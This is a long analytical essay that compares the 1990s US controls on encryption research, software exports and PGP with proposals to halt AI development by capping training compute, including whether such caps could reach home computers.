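# Lessons from the 1990s encryption controls for restricting what ordinary computers may run

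## The comparison and the terms it needs

Encryption scrambles readable data so that only the holder of the right key can restore it. Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only ones using it. Then banks, software firms and private citizens began to need it too, and in the 1990s the United States tried to control strong encryption. As Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, the government classed encryption products as munitions and reviewed strong ones before export. It also promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption module with a spare key for federal agencies. By 2000 it had given up most of the effort. People call the dispute the crypto wars, which Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, described as "a series of legal battles, campaigns, and policy debates" (quoted in Bernstein, 2024, *The sins of the 90s*).

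The encryption dispute is often cited as a precedent in arguments about artificial intelligence. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using new models by the AI company Anthropic. Muth, in *Nach Anthropic-Bann*, predicted that locking up the models would fail just as the encryption ban had. Other critics cite the precedent against a more ambitious idea, halting AI development by capping the computing power that anyone may use to build a model. Such a cap would begin with data centres, but if it had to keep falling, it could eventually reach desktop computers. Can a government control what ordinary computers run, and what can we learn about this from the encryption dispute?

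### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the case against a halt runs like this:

1. A halt on dangerous AI needs a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.
2. Better methods keep lowering the computation that it takes to build a model of a given ability.
3. To go on blocking the same ability, the threshold must follow.
4. At some point it reaches amounts of computation that home computers can supply.
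5. Controls on what such machines run failed for encryption, and they would fail for AI.
6. So the halt fails.

Most of the first four steps come from people who want a halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on training computation among the measures a halt would need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose such limits and concede that, if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". PauseAI's *Implementing a Pause internationally* adds that cheaper, faster chips lower the bar further. Home computers therefore get closer to dangerous abilities as both methods and chips improve. A home computer crossed a cruder limit in 1999, when Apple's Power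 Mac G4 reached a billion arithmetic operations a second and so, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*, fell into the same legal category as munitions.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building controls into chips, makes a serious case against step 3. It argues that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use the better models to build countermeasures against the weaker ones. Rules would then have to cover only the frontier as it moves, and older dangerous abilities could spread without disaster. That may be right for a regime that lets the frontier move, but it helps a halt much less, because a halt stops the progress that is supposed to supply the countermeasures. Scher and colleagues instead target step 2. They would restrict research into better methods so that the threshold would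 not have to fall as fast, or at all.

Step 5 draws on the history of the 1990s controls. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) gives the usual lesson, that export controls struggle against software that people can copy at almost no cost, and calls the parallel with frontier AI close. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* says more bluntly that nobody can put export controls on mathematics. Vermeer is more careful. He thinks the controls very likely did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, probably the ones the security agencies worried about most, got it anyway. Whether that counts as failure depends on what a control is for. If one dangerous model in the wrong hands would be a catastrophe, a control that only slows down everybody else does little to prevent it.

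Step 6 claims too much even if we grant the first five steps. They show only that a halt resting on a compute threshold stops working once home computers can reach that threshold, and a halt that breaks down after ten years still gains ten years. Some critics would end the argument differently, by objecting to what the controls would do if they worked. Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, doubts that a global pause could achieve its aims, but adds that if it could, the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Muffett, in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, likewise expects laws that cap how much computing power a person may have at home. Scher and colleagues come close to this view. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable whether or not it worked.

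### Keys, ciphers and programs

A cipher is a method for scrambling data, and a key is a number that determines how the method works in a particular use. Designers commonly publish the method, so secrecy depends on the key. An attacker who knows the method can always try every key in turn.

How long that would take depends on the key's length in bits, or binary digits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. In the 1990s the United States capped the keys in exported software at 40 bits, according to Freethink's *Governing AGI*. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion keys, and a computer that tests a million keys a second gets through all of them in under thirteen days. With 56 bits the same computer needs roughly 2,300 years, and with 128 bits about 10²⁵ years. Legitimate users hardly notice the difference, because encrypting a message takes little more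 effort with a long key than with a short one. Key length suited lawmakers because they could write a single number into a rule. But the number aged badly, because a computer a thousand times faster offsets about ten bits.

In shared-key encryption, the sender and the recipient use the same key. The method is fast, but they must first share the key without anyone else seeing it, which is difficult for two strangers on a network. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, removes this difficulty by giving each person a pair of keys. Anyone can use a person's public key to lock a message, and only the matching private key can unlock it.

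A toy version of RSA, a well-known public-key method, shows how this can work. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of a private number, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original number. An eavesdropper who split 33 into 3 and 11 could work out the 7. Anyone can split 33, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to do the same on existing computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

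That difficulty is an unproven assumption. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls such assumptions shaky, though private messaging and web browsing depend on them. Attackers also have faster ways to attack RSA than trying every key, so an RSA key must be far longer than a shared key to give the same protection, and the two key lengths can't be compared directly. Most systems combine the methods, using a public key to send a shared key and the shared key to encrypt the message.

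Every operation in the toy example is school arithmetic. A general-purpose computer, a machine that can run any program its owner loads, performs the same operations when it adds up a spreadsheet, so encryption needs no special parts or rare materials. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) remembers receiving a T-shirt in Sri Lanka about twenty-five years ago with the complete source code of a cipher called Blowfish printed on the back. Anyone who typed that code into a computer would have had strong encryption. Programmers in Germany had written that version, and he says the law would have treated it as a weapon if they had written it in the United States.

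### Training, running and the graphics card

A current AI model is also a file, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training finds the weights. A computer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model, which specialists call inference, means using the weights to answer a new question without changing them.

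Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text, and running takes two FLOP per weight for each token the model reads or writes. For a model with ten billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, training takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, while a 500-token reply takes about 10¹³, roughly six billion times less. A strong gaming card that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about nineteen years for the training and a tenth of a second for the reply's arithmetic. The reply would take longer in practice because the card also has to fetch the weights from memory.

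A home computer that could never have trained a model may run it without trouble once somebody else has trained it and released the weights. A cap on training computation does not prevent this, as Scher and colleagues accept. Their scheme is meant to stop dangerous models from being trained in the first place. They write that once such a model exists, governments would have to control running as well as training, with more invasive measures.

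Graphics cards (GPUs) were designed for games, but they also suit neural networks. To draw a scene, a GPU works out the position and colour of millions of points by applying the same few multiplications and additions to all of them at once. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers, which can be split up in the same way. The chips in AI data centres were developed from graphics cards. Analysts usually state the size of a computing cluster in H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit.

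The argument depends partly on how different AI chips are from the chips in ordinary computers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) holds that AI systems have no distinct hardware or software elements that a government could restrict without impeding ordinary computing. Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), defends a proposed US–Chinese agreement called Plan A and describes AI chips as very different from consumer hardware. He argues that an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. Each is partly right. Both kinds of chip do the same basic arithmetic, which no rule can forbid. But data-centre chips also have more memory and much faster links to neighbouring chips, so a rule can identify them by performance for as long as that performance gap lasts.

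Owners of home machines could try to make up for the gap by joining many machines over the internet, which engineers call decentralised training. Alexander reports that the largest successful run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that it used proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. These figures are reassuring about today's frontier but less relevant to step 4, which concerns a fixed level of ability whose cost keeps dropping.

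A halt might also become hard to enforce long before the threshold falls to what a home computer can do. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size of training run below which inspectors could no longer expect to find the hardware. The estimate is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is actively hiding anything, and concealment may raise it. At Alexander's price, that many chips would be worth $400 million. If the estimate is right, the first machines to escape control would be in warehouses, and encryption on home computers is a poor guide to controlling those.

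### Four targets of control

"Controlling encryption" and "controlling AI" each cover at least four different things that a government might try to restrict.

| Target | Encryption | AI | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing knowledge | Papers and books on ciphers | Papers on better training methods | Researchers and publishers |
| Distributing software | Sending a cipher program abroad | Selling or posting a model's weights | Companies, and anyone with a copy |
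| Making hardware | Building a chip with a spare key into telephones | Licensing, tracking or altering AI chips | A small number of manufacturers |
| Using a machine at home | Running a strong cipher on one's own computer | Training or running a model on one's own graphics card | Every owner of a computer |

The line between publishing and distributing can look absurd. The New Indian Express' *Holding Fable embargo as mirror* reports that in 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book of about 900 pages. E-mailing the code abroad was a crime, but mailing the book abroad was lawful, even though the recipient could retype the code.

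*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts algorithms and data, which are intangible, with chips, which governments can control directly. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* criticizes controls on models but accepts that chips are easier to control, because they are heavy and few firms make them, whereas a trained model is a file that can cross a border in seconds. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* adds a civil-liberties reason to prefer hardware controls, because restricting software or publication would require close surveillance of engineers and researchers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds substantial evidence that high-end chips moved illicitly after the United States restricted their export, but smugglers have to obtain and carry each chip, whereas a program has to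 leak only once.

People who argue from encryption to AI tend to confuse the steps in the table. Step 1 is a rule about hardware and the large installations that house it. For step 2, Scher and colleagues propose restricting knowledge. Step 5 is about use at home, yet the evidence for it comes mostly from export rules, which restricted sending software abroad but did not forbid Americans to run strong encryption on their home computers. This mismatch could mean that home use would be harder to control than distribution was, or easier. If the government could not stop distribution, where it had companies to threaten, it would presumably do worse against every household. But distribution was hard to stop because a copy costs nothing and is immediately useful, whereas a training run on a desktop takes chips, electricity and a great deal of time.

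A government can also restrict home computers by regulating the companies that make their chips. Plan A proposes this as a fallback. If production of consumer hardware seemed on track to double, manufacturers might have to redesign phone and laptop chips so that nobody could train AI on them. The duty would then fall on a few companies and nobody would have to inspect homes, though owners would still have computers that could not do certain work. Vermeer, however, writes that effective control of the physical assets may not be possible if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose machines. The redesigned chips would have to block the arithmetic used for training but allow the arithmetic used for games, and the two are largely the same.

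## 1975–1982: attempts to restrict research on encryption

The American government long dominated both the use of ciphers and research on them, and it kept most of the research secret. From 1952 the main employer of researchers was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the Army cryptologist William Friedman made nine inventions between 1933 and 1944, and the Army thought two of them too sensitive even for a secret patent application. Congress later paid him $100,000 because secrecy had kept him from profiting from his work. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, complained in 1980 that the NSA had even classified a Friedman paper that had circulated freely for thirty years.

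Computers created a demand for encryption outside the classified community, because federal agencies kept personal records on them and banks were starting to use them to move money. The National Bureau of Standards, which set the government's computer standards, wanted a single cipher for all unclassified federal data. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) describes how the bureau asked for proposals in 1973, received few, asked again in 1974 and chose a cipher from IBM after consulting the NSA. In January 1977 the bureau published the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the first cipher standard the government had published for use outside the classified community.

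### The dispute over the DES key

A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. The NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was long enough, and critics alleged that the agency had forced IBM to weaken the cipher.

In August 1976 the bureau held a workshop on how long it would take to try every key. Bureau officials said it would take 17,000 years with their existing machines. Most participants thought an attacker could build a special machine in two to ten years for $10–12 million. The finished machine would need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine, with many chips working in parallel, could do it in a day.

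With a key just 23 bits longer, the $72 million machine would have needed about 23,000 years instead of a day, if it tested keys at the same rate.

Critics also suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit. The NSA had indirectly helped with the cipher's substitution tables and had asked IBM not to discuss some of what the company learned during testing. Participants in a second workshop, in September 1977, judged the cipher sound, but some objected that they could not assess it fully without all the design criteria. The Senate committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but critics could not verify much of this because the committee's full study was classified.

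The two sides in the dispute over DES's key length were partly arguing about different periods. Most scientists the committee consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and they were right. But people kept using DES much longer, and in the late 1990s machines broke it by trying keys until they found the right one.

### Public-key cryptography

In 1976, while the bureau was settling on DES, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*. They showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line others were listening to. They also proposed ciphers with separate public and private keys, but had no working example. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon found one, RSA, and formally published it in 1978. Vermeer notes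 that the academics who invented public-key cryptography had funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research.

These researchers published their work openly, and other people could turn it into programs. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, told Congress in 1980 that microprocessors had made it trivial to turn a theoretical procedure into an encryption machine. Any attempt to control the machines would therefore have to start by controlling the ideas behind them.

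The NSA feared that foreign governments might learn from the research and replace ciphers the agency could break, and that academics might publish principles that American codes relied on. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains that even a theoretical paper could do damage because cipher machines stay in service for decades. Some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last through 2030.

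Hellman replied that the agency had little left to protect. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the agency could break only 4% of the traffic it intercepted, and he thought the share was falling fast. He also argued that the United States had the most to lose from weak encryption because it was the most computerized country in the world.

### Grants, letters and patents

The earliest dispute was over who could fund cryptography research. In June 1975 a researcher who worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally do so. Weingarten held up new cryptography grants until the NSF's lawyers reported, six days later, that they could find no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited him and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. When he said he had already checked, they replied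 that they would have to get a law passed. He agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals but would not accept objections without reasons.

The Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the NSF to refuse grants. The House committee published the correspondence and thought it left little doubt about the NSA's intentions. Events in 1980 support the House committee's view. That summer Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. The NSF told Adleman in August that it would not fund parts of his work, and a day later Inman telephoned him to offer NSA money instead. Adleman did not want it, and wondered whether the NSA would stop funding him if it tried to classify his results and he refused.

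The story reached the front page of *The New York Times*, as Landau recalls in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. In December the NSF approved Adleman's grant after all, on condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publication for up to sixty days during a review. MIT objected to this clause, and the NSF negotiated different wording before funding Rivest in September 1981.

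Arms-export law was a more alarming threat because it carried criminal penalties. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, before a symposium that was to include several papers on encryption. He warned that presenting them could break the export rules, because disclosing technical data to foreigners in the audience counted as exporting it, even inside the United States. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to be an NSA employee.

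The IEEE went ahead. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally, and the government took no action. Vermeer attributes the warning to the NSA, but the Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Either way, the researchers had reason to worry, because the rules were so vague that Meyer might have been right.

In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. They thought that a review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, which was not public until the House committee released it in 1980. The State Department then clarified that it meant to control algorithms with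 an advanced cryptographic use, but not basic theory. That line is hard to draw for RSA, which is both a piece of number theory and a usable cipher.

Patent law gave the government clearer powers, but over fewer people. After Davida's university applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him in April 1978 to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. A group in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within the year. Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the scrambler order himself after his reviewers disagreed, because he preferred to err on the side of national security.

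By 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old. Such orders applied only to people who sought patents, so they did not cover researchers who published in a journal without applying for one.

Inman argued publicly for powers that the law did not give him. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he made a public speech. He conceded that the government had few legal means to control private work on ciphers and that he knew of no limits on publishing it within the United States. He wanted the government to have authority over cryptography similar to its power under the Atomic Energy Act to classify private nuclear research. He said that any restriction should cover only a core of critical information, with the burden of proof on the government, review by a court, and compensation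 for anyone who lost money. The House committee found no evidence that the law already made private ideas about ciphers secret, as it did some nuclear information.

### Voluntary review

Inman's appeal and the anger over Davida's case led the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The NSF funded the group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included university administrators, NSA general counsel Daniel Schwartz, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. Davida was also a member.

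Schwartz asked the group to assume that public research could sometimes endanger national security, since secrecy rules prevented him from proving it. The members, who had no security clearances, provisionally accepted the assumption. In May they voted 7–1 to consider a system of restraint on publication. Deavours, who attended as an observer, objected that few of them knew anything about cryptology and that some had been NSA consultants.

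The group turned down compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. It recommended a voluntary trial instead, which worked as follows:

1. The NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
2. It returned each manuscript promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explained them as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
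4. The author and the journal could still ignore the result.

Only Davida dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the procedure, according to Wallerstein. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. At the time, the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so participation was substantial. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might get out, because it saw papers no earlier than the journals did.

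It is less clear why the arrangement later faded, but it had obvious weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, and the arrangement suited a field of a few dozen researchers, most of whom were colleagues. The NSA itself expected private companies to bring many more researchers into the field. Vermeer attributes the later loss of agreement partly to a lack of sustained contact between the government and the private sector. This kind of review would have been much harder in a larger field, such as AI research today. When the Commerce Department considered monitoring technical publications in general, it estimated that 1.5 million American scientific and technical reports had been published in 1978, and it advised against monitoring them.

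Vermeer credits the early consensus with some initial success in governing encryption, but its timing is a reason not to give it much credit. Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976, the government itself had published DES in 1977, and RSA was in print two years before the study group met, so no review could withdraw them. There was also less agreement than he suggests, since Davida rejected any restraint and the NSA thought the arrangement too weak.

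The NSA did see much of the field's work early, and Inman had always been more worried about the next ten years than about what was already in print. The agency could also persuade some authors privately. Deavours listed three articles that *Cryptologia* lost after NSA approaches, all before the voluntary scheme existed. One dealt with an obsolete cipher machine and another with prime numbers relevant to RSA. The third was his own 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians had broken the German Enigma machine before the war. He said he was willing to withhold it but wanted a decent reason. No one can measure the full effect of such requests, because authors may have dropped papers without telling anyone, but the requests did not keep the means of strong encryption from the public.

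The government had firmer legal authority over products. Inman urged great caution about restricting publication at home but said he was much less hesitant about controlling equipment exports. Such controls threatened very little trade at the time, because American firms exported cryptographic devices worth $1.8 million in the 1979 fiscal year.

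## 1991–1996: export controls on encryption software

By the mid-1990s American firms were building encryption into web browsers, office programs and other mass-market software. They sold about half of their output abroad, so export licensing, which had once affected a small trade in cipher machines, now affected a whole industry. A committee of specialists in law, intelligence and computer science examined the licensing system for the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

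The committee concluded that the export controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent for ever. The second was to watch and influence what companies were developing, which was possible because anyone who needed an export licence had to show the government the product.

### The licence procedure

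The government kept two lists of controlled exports. The State Department ran the US Munitions List, which covered weapons, and the Commerce Department ran the Commerce Control List, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses. A company that wanted to sell an encryption program abroad went through these steps:

1. It worked out which list applied. Anything that could keep information secret belonged on the Munitions List by default, whether it was a machine, a chip or a program. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering went on the Commerce list.
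2. If the answer was unclear, the company asked the State Department for a ruling.
3. If the ruling put the product on the Commerce list, the government reviewed it only once, and the company could then generally sell it abroad without asking again.
4. If the product stayed on the Munitions List, the company needed a State Department licence. The NSA judged the risk to national security, but the State Department could also refuse on grounds of foreign policy.
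5. A company that got a licence had to write the permitted uses into its contract with the foreign buyer and take reasonable steps to enforce them.

The two lists differed most in how they handled applications that officials were reluctant to approve. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, consider whether foreigners could already buy something equivalent, and defend its decision before a judge if challenged. The State Department could take as long as it liked, and no court could review its decision. Its reasons were sometimes classified, so the applicant never learned them. When an American bank wanted to use encryption at its branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human-rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

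From 1992, after an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, mass-market software had a fast route to the Commerce list. A program moved there automatically if it used either of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key and met some other conditions meant to keep its encryption weak. It could not let users change the cipher or lengthen the key, and it could not run the same data through both ciphers. Any public key it used to exchange the 40-bit key could have at most 512 bits. To check the cipher, the State Department sent the company sample data and a random key. The company encrypted the data and returned the result, and the program qualified if the result matched the known answer.

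The committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit key limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. By 1995, a researcher with access to ordinary workstations could break a 40-bit key. The State Department had published the detailed conditions in a newsletter rather than in the official regulations, and could change them without consulting the public.

Some users could have stronger encryption. Banks could get it at any strength for moving money, because the government wanted to protect the financial system. American companies could usually get a licence to use it in their own foreign offices, but this was an informal practice they could not rely on. One company's government contacts told it that approval would be a formality, but more than a year later it was still waiting. Until February 1996, even an American taking a laptop with an encryption program on a business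 trip abroad needed a temporary export licence. Few people saw any harm in such trips, yet the government took two years to issue the exemption it had promised, a delay that senior officials agreed was far too long.

### One weak version or two

The law let American companies sell encryption of any strength in the United States. A company could make a strong version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else, or sell the 40-bit version everywhere.

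Writing the second version was fairly cheap, since the programmers mainly had to change the key length and the cipher. Marketing, distributing, supporting and updating two products cost more. A program that ran on fifty kinds of computer became a hundred products to maintain. Customers with offices in several countries also wanted the same software in all of them. Unless Americans would pay enough extra for strong encryption to cover these costs, the company did better with one weak version.

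Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser in the United States and Canada with keys that could be 128 bits or longer. It also offered a version over the internet, with 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Many more Americans used the internet version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace the module with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not bother.

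The export rules therefore weakened encryption inside the United States too. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption products at home. Officials could affect what most people ran on their home computers without inspecting them, because they could influence the few companies that chose the default settings. This did not affect people who changed the settings or installed another program.

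Companies still make this kind of choice. *Sovereign by necessity* recounts that Anthropic responded to the American licence order of June 2026 by disabling the affected models for everyone, because it could not quickly tell foreign customers from domestic ones.

Unpredictable licensing decisions made companies more cautious. Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies replied that they never applied for many products because preliminary talks had led them to expect a refusal, and that the official figures left out months of negotiation before an application. Both accounts can be true, because even a strict regulator will have a high approval rate if companies don't submit doubtful applications. Small firms, which had no export lawyers, were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

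### PGP and the investigation of Phil Zimmermann

The licensing system was based on the assumption that a strong encryption program would have a seller who wanted to stay in business. But Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away his program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which used public-key encryption to protect e-mail. PGP also helped strangers check that a public key belonged to the person it named, by having people they both trusted vouch for it.

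Zimmermann had intended people to pass PGP around on diskettes. In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of electronic discussion groups, where readers abroad could copy it as easily as Americans could. Zimmermann had said that nobody should use or download PGP outside the United States, but the warning had no practical effect. He maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). In The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, his lawyer, Philip Dubois, said that Zimmermann gave the program to friends as a political statement and wanted them to pass it on, but never intentionally exported it.

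By 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation into possible breaches of the export rules. The investigation lasted three years. On 11 January 1996 William Keane, the federal prosecutor in charge, wrote to Dubois that Zimmermann would "not be prosecuted in connection with the posting to USENET in June 1991". Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, published the letter and a statement from Keane's office, which declined to prosecute anyone else over the posting or to give its reasons. Dubois also disclosed that the government had investigated a second person, whom he did not name.

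The case ended without an official explanation, so its end is weak evidence about what the law allowed. Dubois suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law. He also suggested that prosecutors might have feared a court would rule that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. He warned readers that exporting encryption software was still illegal. In *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*, McCullagh (1996) passed on a similar warning from Keane, who had told *The Wall Street Journal* that people should not conclude that the internet was "now free for export".

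The rules were unclear about the internet. The committee could find no formal document establishing who had exported a program if an American put it on an American computer and a foreigner later copied it. The nearest thing was a State Department letter of March 1994, which appeared to allow posting in either of two ways. The person posting the file could make it reachable only from computers in the United States and Canada, or could change its name every few minutes and display the current name in a public notice reserving the program for American and Canadian use. A foreigner who read the notice could ignore it. The letter also did not bind the department in dealing with anyone but its recipient.

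The committee thought that officials had a coherent reason to worry about PGP. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no plausible threat to American intelligence, but twenty million might be. But the regulations did not mention the number of users, so the government could act only against the export itself, which was complete as soon as one copy left the country. A conviction could have deterred other programmers, but by the time prosecutors were investigating, it could not have recalled the copies of PGP already abroad.

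### Source code in print

Printed books gave programmers another way to send source code abroad. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained working encryption programs, and American copies came with a floppy disk of the same code. When an engineer, Philip Karn, asked the State Department about exporting both, it allowed the book but not the disk. Cryptographers mocked the decision, pointing out that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

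The National Research Council's committee gave the best defence of the ruling, arguing that one barrier is rarely enough to keep something from an adversary, so governments put up several. Having to type in the code takes work and leads to mistakes, which will stop some people. The committee also pointed out that if the disk had been exportable, officials would have found it hard to refuse other encryption software. Even so, it concluded that the rules looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to such extremes.

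The PGP book that MIT Press published in 1995 used the same opening. A reader abroad could buy it, scan the pages with character-recognition software and have a working program within hours, according to phreak-fm (2026), a small blog. That seems optimistic for a book of about 900 pages. If each page had 3,000 characters and the scanner misread one in a thousand, someone would have to find and fix about 2,700 errors, any of which might stop the program from working. This was a real barrier of the sort the committee described, but only one person had to get past it, because everyone else could copy the corrected file.

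### Surveys of foreign products

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could get strong encryption without buying it from Americans. To show this, the firm Trusted Information Systems began counting encryption products around the world in 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries, and 963 American ones.

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated the foreign part of this survey at George Washington University. They posted requests for information to specialist mailing lists and searched trade magazines, buyers' guides and the web. They found 805 products from 35 countries, with the most from the United Kingdom (139) and Germany (104). At least 167 used ciphers with longer keys than DES. Of these, 123 used Triple DES, which applies DES three times, and 54 used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with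 a 128-bit key, with some products offering more than one cipher.

Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this work. That is a reason to check the method, but the survey published its list, and it is easy to verify that a product exists. A more serious problem is that a list of products does not show how good they are or how many people use them. When the National Research Council's committee looked at the Trusted Information Systems survey, the company had brochures for all of the more than 800 products listed but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious flaws in the products. One British program accepted a one-character key, and several others let users choose keys so short that the strength of the cipher hardly mattered. The committee had no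 reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). Readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter suggested about 600 products, and the researchers found the rest through Wikipedia, app stores and the software-sharing site GitHub. They counted 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, and 44% of the foreign products were free. The foreign total was lower than in 1999, but neither team claimed to have found every product, and very few products appeared in both surveys. Foreign developers advertised their products as being as strong as American ones.

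Schneier and colleagues were arguing against a different policy, laws that would force companies to build in a way for the police to read encrypted data. Their survey supports the argument that criminals could switch to a foreign product if an American one became unsafe for them. It is weaker evidence about the 1990s, because the United States had given up most of its export controls long before the survey. They also claim that the 1999 survey showed that the controls "did nothing" to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. A count of foreign products cannot show this, because it does not measure how many there would have been without the controls, or how many people would have used encryption if it had come with their American software.

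### Who could still get strong encryption

The National Research Council's committee addressed the use of encryption more directly and thought both sides were partly right. In its view, the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies dominated the market for ordinary software, and foreign firms had not filled the gap with programs that had strong encryption built in. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no foreign general-purpose software with any encryption. Separate encryption programs were available, but people used them less because they were less convenient.

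The controls may not explain all of the low use of encryption abroad, since few people used it in the United States either, where it was legal at any strength. The committee thought that the export rules and a lack of interest in security probably both contributed, but it could not say how much each did.

How easily someone could get strong encryption depended on their skill and resources. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and some of the foreign governments whose messages American intelligence wanted to read already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. Large companies could also develop their own systems if enough was at stake. The committee guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download an encryption program from the internet. Smaller companies and poorer governments depended more on products from established sellers, so the controls affected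 them more. But even they might use pirated American software, and the committee noted that the hostile states of most interest to American intelligence were among the least likely to respect copyright.

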